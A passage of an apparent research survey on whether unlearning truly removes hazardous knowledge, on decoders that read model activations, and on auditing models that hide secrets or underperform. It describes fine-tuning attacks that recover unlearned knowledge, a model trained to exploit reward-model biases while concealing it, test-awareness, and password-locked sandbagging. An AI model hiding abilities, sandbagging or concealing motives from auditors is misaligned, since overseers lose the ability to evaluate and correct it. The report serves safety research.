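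They also tested hazardous knowledge, using 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, so the model had to write its own answers. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning. Three unlearning methods lowered the average to between 1.00 and 1.67, and fine-tuning on general background from public sources raised it to between 5.08 and 5.20. By the earlier formula, that recovers 83% to 85% of the loss.

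These marks indicate that the model was giving relevant answers again, but no expert checked whether the answers were correct, so the marks are better evidence about unlearning than about how dangerous the model is.

A small experiment suggests why harmless text can have this effect. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" repeatedly appeared side by side. They made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to add "Mark" again, although the new lists never included it.

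The pair of names returned more often when the original training had linked them more strongly. With the longest fine-tuning tested, the pair returned in every case if it had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 97% of cases if five times, in 23% if three times, and never if once. Many unlearning methods make each word of an unwanted text less likely but leave the associations between words in place, so restoring one word can bring back the others.

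If the same holds for real subjects, the best-connected knowledge will be the hardest to remove. This pattern also explains why the choice of fine-tuning text matters. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on gibberish instead, the pair returned in only 9% of cases.

After unlearning with RMU, the model readily regained its ability to pick the right answer from a list, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences about the forgotten material. A researcher who used only multiple-choice questions would therefore have called the unlearning a failure, even though sentence completion alone might have suggested success. Hu and colleagues add that later work by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), reached similar findings.

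### Reports of durable forgetting

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025). Its method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions it should forget and to keep the original model's answers to questions it should remember.

JensUn's main innovation is its measure of how far the model's output is from the desired one. Developers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which produces a gradient of size 2(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the model gives to the desired word. This gradient is largest when *q* is near zero. Before unlearning, a model would hardly ever say "No idea", so training starts with large changes that can damage its other abilities. JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose gradient has size *q*(1 − *q*) ln((1 + *q*)/*q*). When *q* is 0.01, the gradient size is about 0.05,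 compared with 1.98 for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The smaller initial changes let developers train for longer without ruining the model.

Singh and colleagues tested unlearning on 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials. They asked each question in many wordings and counted a fact as forgotten only if every answer was wrong. By this standard, a Llama model with three billion parameters knew 76% of the facts before unlearning and none afterwards. Its general answers remained almost as good as before.

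They then fine-tuned the model on related history questions whose answers it was supposed to keep, and it regained 23% of the forgotten facts. A version unlearned for longer reached only 3%, while a model treated with gradient difference rose from 2% to 53%. In a harder test, similar to Deeb and Roger's, they fine-tuned a JensUn model on the forgotten facts from two topics and tested it on the other three, where accuracy rose to 15% at most.

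This is much better than any of the usable models in Che and colleagues' table. But RMU also did fairly well in the same experiments. It went from 12% after unlearning to 24% after fine-tuning on the related questions, which by the share-recovered formula is 12 of 64 lost points, or 19%. Che and colleagues recovered 70% from an RMU model, and Deeb and Roger found most of the knowledge intact in theirs. Obscure historical facts may be easier to delete than biology, or these attacks may have been weaker, in which case JensUn might not withstand the ones that worked on RMU elsewhere.

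The results may also depend on how the models were questioned. Singh and colleagues had them write their answers, but Hu and colleagues found with RMU that a model can fail to write an answer that it can still recognise. It is also unclear how well JensUn works on larger subjects. When Singh and colleagues had a model forget ten famous people, it could still answer 6% of direct questions about them, and with twenty people it could answer 17%. A whole field of biology would be much harder to make a model forget than twenty people.

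All these figures come from JensUn's designers, who tested models of up to eight billion parameters. Outsiders have attacked some of the older methods far more thoroughly. At least four other teams have attacked RMU, with the results described above. RepNoise was designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger obtained a RepNoise model from its developers and, after trying many variations, recovered as much from it as they could from the original model. Both methods looked strong when their designers first presented them. Outsiders should test JensUn just as thoroughly before a developer relies on it for a release.

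Research published in 2026 refines earlier findings without overturning them. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify unlearning by whether fine-tuning can reverse it and whether it damages what the model should keep. They did not find the ideal outcome, irreversible forgetting that leaves everything else intact, in any of their main experiments.

Their results show that a low score can be misleading. They put Yi-6B, a Chinese open-weight model, through a hundred successive rounds of unlearning. In a mild version, its accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 80.0%. In a harsh version, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1%. The forgetting was permanent, but the model also permanently lost material it was supposed to keep, on which its accuracy ended up at 1.8%. Both models had looked ruined after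 unlearning, but the harsh version had shifted the activations about twelve times as far.

The objection about reteaching applies more strongly to these experiments than to Deeb and Roger's, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the forgotten material itself. However, they report that a tenth of the material was enough to restore performance.

Xu and colleagues also describe a case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without general collapse, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on related material raised it only to 46.9%, recovering 22% of the loss. In another run, fine-tuning on unrelated text recovered just 7%. But the model had not forgotten everything, and unlearning lowered its scores by 10 to 14 points on material it should have kept. The attacks also used only text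 from outside the forgotten material, so an attacker who had some of that material might do better.

In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) present an unlearning method that resists reworded questions and several kinds of adversarial prompt. They acknowledge that it is vulnerable to an attacker who has both the weights and the original forgotten data. They attribute this to training that pushes the model just far enough to stop it from producing the material, leaving no margin of safety. BLADE makes all its changes in an adapter, and switching the adapter off restores the original model. The researchers consider this an advantage, and it is convenient for a company that runs the model itself. But a developer who published the adapter as a separate file would also be giving away the original model.

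BLADE's models also differ from ignorant ones in how they guess. In one test on invented authors, a model that had never seen the facts gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166, because some were easy to guess. The model that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues had treated with BLADE gave them 0.002, because its training had spread probability so widely that it no longer favored sensible guesses. The model had learned to avoid the subject, which may be enough for a chatbot on a company's own servers but is weaker protection once the weights are public.

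In their survey of research up to mid-2026, Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the three families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting. They also argue that hazardous knowledge is one of the cases that require it, since a determined attacker can get past suppression. For now, a developer planning an open release should assume that an attacker can recover most of what the model has unlearned, though JensUn is a reason to think this could change.

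### Fine-tuning as a stress test for prompts

Che and colleagues also wanted to know whether tampering could help auditors of closed models estimate what prompts might bring out. They borrowed the idea from engineering, where a building has to withstand several times its expected load because nobody can foresee every load. Auditors likewise can't foresee every prompt, but they can test a model with tampering, which is more severe than prompting.

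On each of the 65 models, Che and colleagues tried two kinds of fine-tuning, one that changed all the weights and one that trained an adapter. On 64 of them, the better of the two recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks.

They had chosen those prompt attacks themselves, so they added a stricter check. Colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute attacked the models with a method they did not disclose to the rest of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. An auditor who didn't know about the institute's attack could therefore have used fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of how well that attack would work.

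Gentler forms of tampering, such as removing the least important weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text, recovered less knowledge, but the amount tended to rise and fall with the success of the prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result that prompting would produce, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when they included tampering. The improvement was modest, but tampering also took much less computation than the automated prompt searches.

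Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to find more than prompts do. The test measures how one altered version of the model answers an ordinary prompt. That score could be lower than the best that some prompt could get from the unaltered model, because an unusual prompt might contain a cue that the fine-tuning never supplied. Ruling this out would require searching every possible prompt, which is impossible and is what the shortcut was meant to avoid.

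The experiment contains exceptions. Fine-tuning fell short of the public attacks on one model and of the private attack on five. The best prompt attack also beat the best tampering attack on the original Llama model, before any unlearning, raising its score from 70% to 75% rather than 71%.

The result of 64 out of 65 does not show that the method will work on 98% of new models, because the 65 models are not independent cases. Nearly all of them are snapshots from eight training runs that started with the same model. The exceptions also rose from one to five when the institute used a new attack, which suggests that better prompt attacks could produce more.

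The pattern was more consistent across attacks than across tests. Che and colleagues tried a different biology test from the institute and found that, after accounting for the models' ordinary WMDP scores, most tampering results were weak predictors of performance on it. They saw a similar advantage for fine-tuning in a separate experiment, but it covered only nine models, most of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests.

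Judging unlearning by tampering attacks can also be too cautious. Tampering raised the rerouted model's WMDP score to 66%, but no prompt attack in the main comparison got it above 28%. The 66% figure is the relevant one for an open-weight release, since anyone can fine-tune the model, but it may greatly overstate what users can extract from a closed model today. It does show the developer that the closed model still contains the knowledge, and that its safety depends on nobody finding the right prompt or stealing the weights.

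## What can be read from a model's activations

Activation decoding reads a model's activations to find what the model knows. Unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't change the weights. Decoders have recovered words that researchers had trained models never to state, and traces of material that unlearning was supposed to remove. Their output also includes fabrications, and prompts alone sometimes work just as well. No experiment described here used decoders to recover anything as elaborate as a working procedure.

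### Vocabulary projection and probes

At each step, a language model multiplies its last activation by a matrix *W* to score every word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible continuation, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist described in 2020, multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the same *W* and lists the fragments with the highest scores. If "gold" is the leading candidate halfway through the layers and later layers suppress it, it may be near the top of this list even though it never appears in the reply.

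This requires no training, only the activations and *W*. But *W* is fitted to the last layer, and a middle layer may encode the same information in a form that *W* can't decode. A list of fragments is also a poor way to express a relation, such as who is hiding what from whom. Sparse autoencoders are somewhat more expressive. They split an activation into a few components from a large learned set, and a researcher labels each component by looking at the passages where it is strongest.

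A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To find out whether a model distinguishes true sentences from false ones, the researcher records its activations *h* on many sentences of each kind and fits a list of numbers *w* so that *w* · *h* is usually positive for the true ones and negative for the false ones. If the rule also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about the distinction. A probe tests only for the distinction labeled in its training examples, so it suits an auditor who already knows what to look for. A powerful probe can also learn to make the distinction itself from those examples, in which case its success reveals little about the model.

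### Oracles that answer questions

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a plain-language question about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles for four models, three of them open-weight. Each oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with an adapter attached. The researchers rescale the activations to match the oracle's own and add them at placeholder symbols in the question.

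The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions that an assistant had received, such as what tone to adopt. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it guessed the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. The researchers knew every answer from the text. They never trained the oracles on activations from a fine-tuned model, so an oracle would have to generalize well beyond its training to find a planted secret.

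### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs someone to ask the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, presents a decoder that describes an activation unprompted. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation resembles the original, the description must have conveyed something about it.

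Let *h* be the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction. The reconstruction error is the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between them. To put this on a scale, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the mean activation, *h̄*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions and always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the error is 30% of the error from always guessing the mean. The score measures how accurately the activations are reconstructed, not what share of the statements in the descriptions are true.

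During the main training, nobody labels what an activation contains. The verbalizer writes descriptions, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) favors those from which the reconstructor best rebuilds the activation. This objective doesn't require readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far. In early runs without this initial training, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the score kept rising.

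The two models might also have developed a private code hidden in ordinary-looking sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

A good reconstruction is still weaker evidence of insight than it appears. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a reconstructor the last 12 word fragments of the original text and no description, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. A verbalizer could therefore score well by copying recent text, which would tell the reader nothing new. Their standard NLA copied fairly little, averaging 2.8 consecutive fragments, but a variant that received 12 neighbouring activations averaged 11.2.

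Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found better evidence by editing a description and observing the effect on the model's output. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, before Claude had written any of the second. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made matching changes elsewhere, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. When they added the difference strongly enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time and some of the results were clumsy, but the description had evidently captured information that Claude was using.

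### Finding planted secrets

Audit tools can be scored more clearly on test models with planted secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three kinds. One plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never states it. Another gives answers, such as health advice, that assume the user's gender, but denies knowing it when asked. The third follows an encoded instruction without revealing what the instruction is. The training examples for the first two never stated the word or the gender, so the models had to infer them. After training, all three kinds used their secrets about as well as an ordinary model that had been told them.

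A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from the output of one method at a time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders both helped, which showed that the secrets were present in the activations, but an easier, prompt-only method did best in all three settings. It consists of writing the opening words of a turn in the conversation and letting the audited model continue. Some hosted services don't allow this, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it.

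Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the same kinds of model. An oracle named the hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best prompt-only method on two of the three secrets and did worse on the third. At 21%, an oracle is far from a reliable lie detector, but it does far better than blind guessing would on an open-ended question. The game does make the word fairly easy to extract, because the model's hints are meant to help people guess it.

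NLAs can also find hidden words, even in models they were not trained on. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open-weight models and applied them unchanged to fine-tuned copies that each concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizer described the activation at every word fragment in the text, and the hidden word appeared in 14% to 27% of these descriptions.

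Torrielli and colleagues controlled for what they call "text inversion", the common objection that decoders of this kind may just restate the text the model is reading. They gave the three copies of each model identical text that contained none of the secret words. At positions in that text, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time, a difference the text can't explain because it was the same for every copy.

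Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned copy and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The subtraction should cancel what the two models share and leave mainly what the fine-tuning changed. They tested 20 secret words in each of four models and recovered the word from most copies. The method often worked on activations from before the user's question began, so the auditor didn't need a clever question and the model didn't have to write anything.

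They also trained the NLAs further on such differences, using six of the secret words, and tested them on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese open-weight model, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. These results show that NLAs can find a hidden word, but not whether they are needed, because neither team reports how often prompts alone would have revealed the words.

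Blasi Núñez and colleagues did include a prompt-only comparison in another test. They used three copies of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice. A language model acting as auditor tried to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, and another model used a rubric to grade its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant it had identified the subject. The table includes the activation difference lens, an older method that combines vocabulary projection with other ways of comparing two models.

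| Fine-tuned on | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three decoders beat prompting on average, but the prompt-only auditor could send no more than five prompts. A model that gives reckless financial advice would probably reveal this to anyone who asked it enough questions about money. The NLA's descriptions tended to open with the format of the text, such as a blog article, and mention the subject only in passing, which seems to have misled the auditor.

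The hardest planted secret in these studies was a motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on an invented academic paper. The paper claimed that reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, share certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Claude to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent that could use an NLA and talk to Claude identified this motive without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

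The NLA mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviours to their cause, and did not significantly increase the number the agent found. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who had picked that layer could have missed the motive. Some of the information in the descriptions may also have come from the verbalizer's own training instead of the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, which had already been trained on the invented paper. Torrielli and colleagues' result is less open to this doubt, since their verbalizers had no earlier exposure to the fine-tuned copies.

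Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, and counted a conversation if any of 50 sampled descriptions of its activations referred to a test. More than 5% of conversations met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Claude never voiced the suspicion. Among real coding sessions, 2 of 50 met the standard, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate fell or stayed level when the researchers made test questions more realistic, which is expected if the descriptions tracked a real suspicion. These rates can be used to compare one test with another, but they can't establish how often Claude actually held the belief, because outside the laboratory nobody has an independent record of what a model believes.

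### What decoders make up

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading, which anyone with the text can check. In one example, the text concerned Korean historical records, and the description named a famous chronicle that is real and fits the subject, but that the text never mentioned. The verbalizer seems to have identified the theme and filled in the details from general knowledge.

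Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that pattern to be typical. Broad claims about a text's subject were more often right than claims about particular names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training, so longer training does not seem to reduce it. They could check only claims about the text. There is nothing to check a statement such as "the model suspects a trick" against, and no obvious reason to trust it more than the quotations.

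Oracles have a similar weakness, and the question makes it worse by giving them something plausible to build on. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked why an assistant had answered a request about electronic locks as it did, gave a confident account of memorable brand names. A verbalizer that mentions Russian without any cue is somewhat stronger evidence that the activation had something to do with Russian than an oracle's answer to a question would be. The researchers caution that their oracles' narrow training probably made the errors more frequent.

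Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final phase of training, in which another language model rewarded statements it could verify and penalized those it could refute. Accuracy improved substantially with little loss elsewhere. But when they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the verbalizer learned to make vague statements that were safe but almost useless, such as describing a university event as "likely academic."

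They also found that a decoder can become less informative while its reconstructions improve. Results on all their tests improved sharply early in training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem or when a piece of prose was written, though the reconstruction score kept rising. The verbalizer has limited space, and it may not contain what an auditor wants to know if other details are more useful for rebuilding the activation.

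### Activations after unlearning

Reading the activations offers a second way, besides fine-tuning, to check whether unlearning has removed knowledge.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a proof that a model's activations can still contain a fact when its replies reveal nothing about it. The proof relies on the fact that adding the same number to every word's score doesn't change the probabilities the model calculates from those scores. For example, if three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and they stay the same if 5 is added to every score. So if shifting an activation in some direction raises every word's score equally, information stored along that direction never affects the reply.

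More generally, let ε measure how unevenly a shift in that direction changes the scores, and let *V* be the variance that the hidden answer produces along it. Under the proof's assumptions, the information about the answer that reaches the output is at most ε²*V*. If ε is zero, none reaches the output, however large *V* is. Unlearning could therefore fully pass the usual tests while leaving the knowledge in place. The proof shows that this is possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

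Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer to write answers from the activations. They trained the decoders on 80% of the questions the models had been trained to forget and tested them on the other 20%. The questions were about invented authors, news stories and biology, with the biology questions taken from WMDP without their answer options. In most cases, the decoders recovered more from the inner layers than appeared in the models' replies. When asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, three unlearned models replied 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders attached to a late layer gave the correct year, 2005.

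RMU had looked strong when Li and colleagues tested it with simple probes that chose among fixed options, but it looked much weaker against decoders that wrote out answers.

There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. Each decoder began as the unlearned model's own output layer and then trained on most of the forgotten material, so the procedure is a limited form of relearning. The test questions were new to the decoder, but 400 of the training and test questions concerned only 20 invented authors. Unless the split kept each author's questions together, learning some facts about an author could help with the rest. Running the same procedure on a model that had never seen the material would have shown how much the decoders learned in training and how much they read from the activations. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models with the original but not with such a model.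 Their summary also overstates the advantage of their own unlearning method. It gives a 61% reduction in verbatim recall after relearning compared with a rival method, but the scores in their results, 26.8 and 41.3, amount to a 35% reduction.

The researchers also tested the unlearned models without reading their activations. They sampled many replies and scored how much leaked within 64 attempts. On the news questions, models treated with the five earlier unlearning methods scored between 83 and 93, compared with 96 for the original model. Sixty-four attempts leave a lot of room for lucky guesses, but the result suggests that prompting alone can recover some of the "hidden" knowledge.

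Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, supply the missing comparison. They worked with an original model that knew a set of facts, an unlearned version, and an ignorant model that had never learned them. Activation patching means copying activations from one model into another partway through a computation. Lee and colleagues copied activations from the unlearned model into the original and measured how much less likely the original became to give the right answer. Then they did the same with activations from the ignorant model. For each layer,

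share erased = (drop with the unlearned model's activations) / (drop with the ignorant model's activations)

If the unlearned model's activations disrupt the answer as much as the ignorant model's do, the share is 1 and the layer has lost the fact. If they barely disrupt it, the fact is still there. Comparing against the ignorant model controls for the possibility that the original model's later layers supply the answer, because those layers would contribute equally in both cases.

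In one example, the unlearned answer was "historical fiction". At the thirteenth layer the two drops were 0.299 and 1.299, so unlearning had erased 23% of the fact there. Across all the relevant layers the figure was 21%. The logit lens gave 80%, so an auditor who relied on it would have concluded that the fact was mostly erased. Unlearning had apparently rearranged the activations so that the fixed matrix *W* could no longer decode them, although the original model's remaining layers still could.

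Lee and colleagues also tested their measure on 30 models that had learned the facts and 30 that hadn't. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the logit lens. A score of 0.77 best separated the two groups. They also scored 150 unlearned models produced by eight methods. When they picked the best version of each method by the usual criteria, only two of the eight scored above 0.77. Unlearning was especially shallow when a model was trained to reply "I don't know". For one such model, the score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for names, titles and other facts.

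Unlearning can still reach well into a model's layers. A method called NPO scored 0.62 in its usual best version, but about 0.82 when the researchers took the new measure into account in choosing the settings. However, the test used facts about invented authors, which a one-billion-parameter model had learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's experiments suggest that such facts may be easier to remove than those learned in original training, so the result may not carry over to biology.

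### From readable to extractable

These studies are strong evidence that activations contain information a model doesn't reveal, but there is much less evidence that someone could use a decoder to obtain dangerous knowledge.

Activation patching is the clearest example of a test that can show knowledge remains in an unlearned model without giving an outsider a way to extract it. It needs the original model, which still has the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. A developer has that model and can use it to check a release, but an outsider who had it would have no reason to extract anything from the unlearned version.

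Decoders that write in words could in principle reveal more, but the researchers who scored them already knew the answer. Suppose a verbalizer mentions the secret word at 20% of positions and each of two other words at 3%. Over 100 positions, the secret stands out with about 20 mentions, compared with 3 for each of the others. Someone who doesn't know the answer has to consider every word in the descriptions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that their NLAs mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly every model, whatever its secret was. Comparing several fine-tuned copies exposes these recurring words, so a patient investigator could probably still find a secret that is a single common word.

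A procedure is much harder to recover because it consists of many details in the right order, and details are what NLAs get wrong most often. Suppose a decoder could recover each quantity in a cake recipe with 80% accuracy, which would be far better than the hidden-word results. If the errors were independent, it would get all ten quantities right only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and the reader wouldn't know which attempt to trust. The decoder would still show almost every time that the recipe was for cake. Knowing the theme may be enough for an auditor to justify further investigation, but an attacker usually knows it already and lacks the details.

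A decoder may also supply facts from its own weights. Verbalizers and oracles usually start as copies of the model they read. If researchers built one from a model before unlearning and applied it to the unlearned version, it could fill in a forgotten fact, much as it filled in the Korean chronicle, and the output would look like a successful extraction. To rule this out, they would have to run the decoder on a model known to lack the fact too, as Lee and colleagues did with patching. None of these NLA studies tested unlearned models.

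Sometimes the information is available without a decoder. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every phrasing of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text, so the descriptions brought out something that it couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was even more accurate when it read only the text. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which using NLAs and other activation methods to predict how a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour worked no better than using the conversation transcript.

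Critics are right that a fluent description does not prove that a decoder has read anything, and that many studies lack a demanding prompt-only comparison. But Torrielli and colleagues have answered the claim that NLAs only restate the input, at least for single words in lightly fine-tuned models. On present evidence, decoders are better at pointing an auditor towards a secret than at revealing what it is. This could change as decoders improve. A university team achieved the increase from 9.2% to 35.8% on Qwen2.5-7B with a modest amount of extra training.

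### Public decoders

Both oracles and NLAs are already public. Karvonen and colleagues released their code and trained oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released training code and trained NLAs for popular open models, saying they wanted to support further research. Their release included decoders for Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.3 70B, and the later studies by Torrielli, Blasi Núñez and their colleagues depended on it.

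A decoder built for one model can also work on many of its derivatives. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the NLAs for three of the four models reconstructed the activations of lightly fine-tuned copies about as well as those of the originals. The NLA for Llama lost more accuracy, and the one for Qwen became unusable on a version that had been extensively further trained on code. An auditor or anyone else can therefore examine many modified models without the expense of building a decoder for each. Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that recovering concealed information could expose sensitive material and ask users to respect privacy and authorization.

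Withholding the decoders would have slowed outsiders but not stopped them, because they could have trained their own. The main phase of training an NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took 10 processor-hours. All four models in the NLA release had already been public for more than a year, so their developers could not have tested them against NLAs before making them public.

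## Fine-tuning and adapters that make a model disclose what it conceals

Decoders translate a model's internal states and leave the model unchanged. An auditor can instead fine-tune a model, or attach an adapter, so that it uses an ability it was hiding, states facts it would normally withhold, or describes its own hidden behaviour. Researchers have had some success with all three, although prompts alone sometimes worked as well. An attacker would benefit most from recovered abilities and facts, because a description of a behaviour contains little anyone could misuse.

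### Abilities hidden behind a password

When a model scores higher after fine-tuning, the training may have uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by hiding abilities they could measure. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these password-locked models without using the password and compared the resulting scores with those the password had unlocked.

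The main experiments used models with about seven billion parameters and covered programming, mathematics, MMLU questions and finding mistakes in code. When the answers were long, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of a correct answer gives a model much less to learn from than a whole program.

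Recovery also spread between subjects. Training on examples from one branch of mathematics unlocked the others. When the researchers had locked both programming and mathematics, training on one improved the other. This often worked even when each subject had its own password.

Having poor examples was a bigger obstacle than having few. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own hidden level of ability. Auditors may have no better examples if a model is more capable than anyone who could write them. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

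An auditor who can recognize good answers but can't write them can use reinforcement learning to reward the model's better attempts. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and finding mistakes. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics and so produced few correct answers to reward.

These locks came from a late round of fine-tuning, which may be easy to reverse. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the number was still small. A model that hid an ability strategically might also do so in a more complicated way than checking for a password.

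Fine-tuning has been less successful on some other locked models. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned two password-locked Mistral models on correct examples. The models came from *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a study by Felix Hofstätter, Teun van der Weij and colleagues. Accuracy reached 39% on one model and 21% on the other with an adapter, and 28% and 18% with fine-tuning of all the weights. Putting five worked examples in the prompt worked better, giving 58% and 51%.

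Niyigaba and colleagues also tried a more selective method. They compared a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, then retrained only the small components whose links to the others had weakened most. This reached 52% on both models, much better than ordinary fine-tuning but no better overall than the five examples in the prompt.

Prompts may have done well here because nobody had trained these models thoroughly to resist them. Greenblatt and colleagues say their own locked models are a poor test of prompting for this reason. But the weak results from fine-tuning are a warning to auditors, who usually don't know the highest score a model can reach. An auditor who had tried only fine-tuning on the second Mistral model would have seen a score of 21% at best and might have concluded that the model was concealing little.

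Results can also vary widely between runs. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to underperform and then fine-tuned all its weights in five runs. Its average score on MMLU was 64%, with a reported spread of ±19 points.

### An auditing game on deliberate underperformance

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors who did not know. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming. In the main game, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with outside partners, one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest. Some models also had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

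The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying prompts and reading activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three honest models as underperformers. One of the honest models was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors suspected it partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

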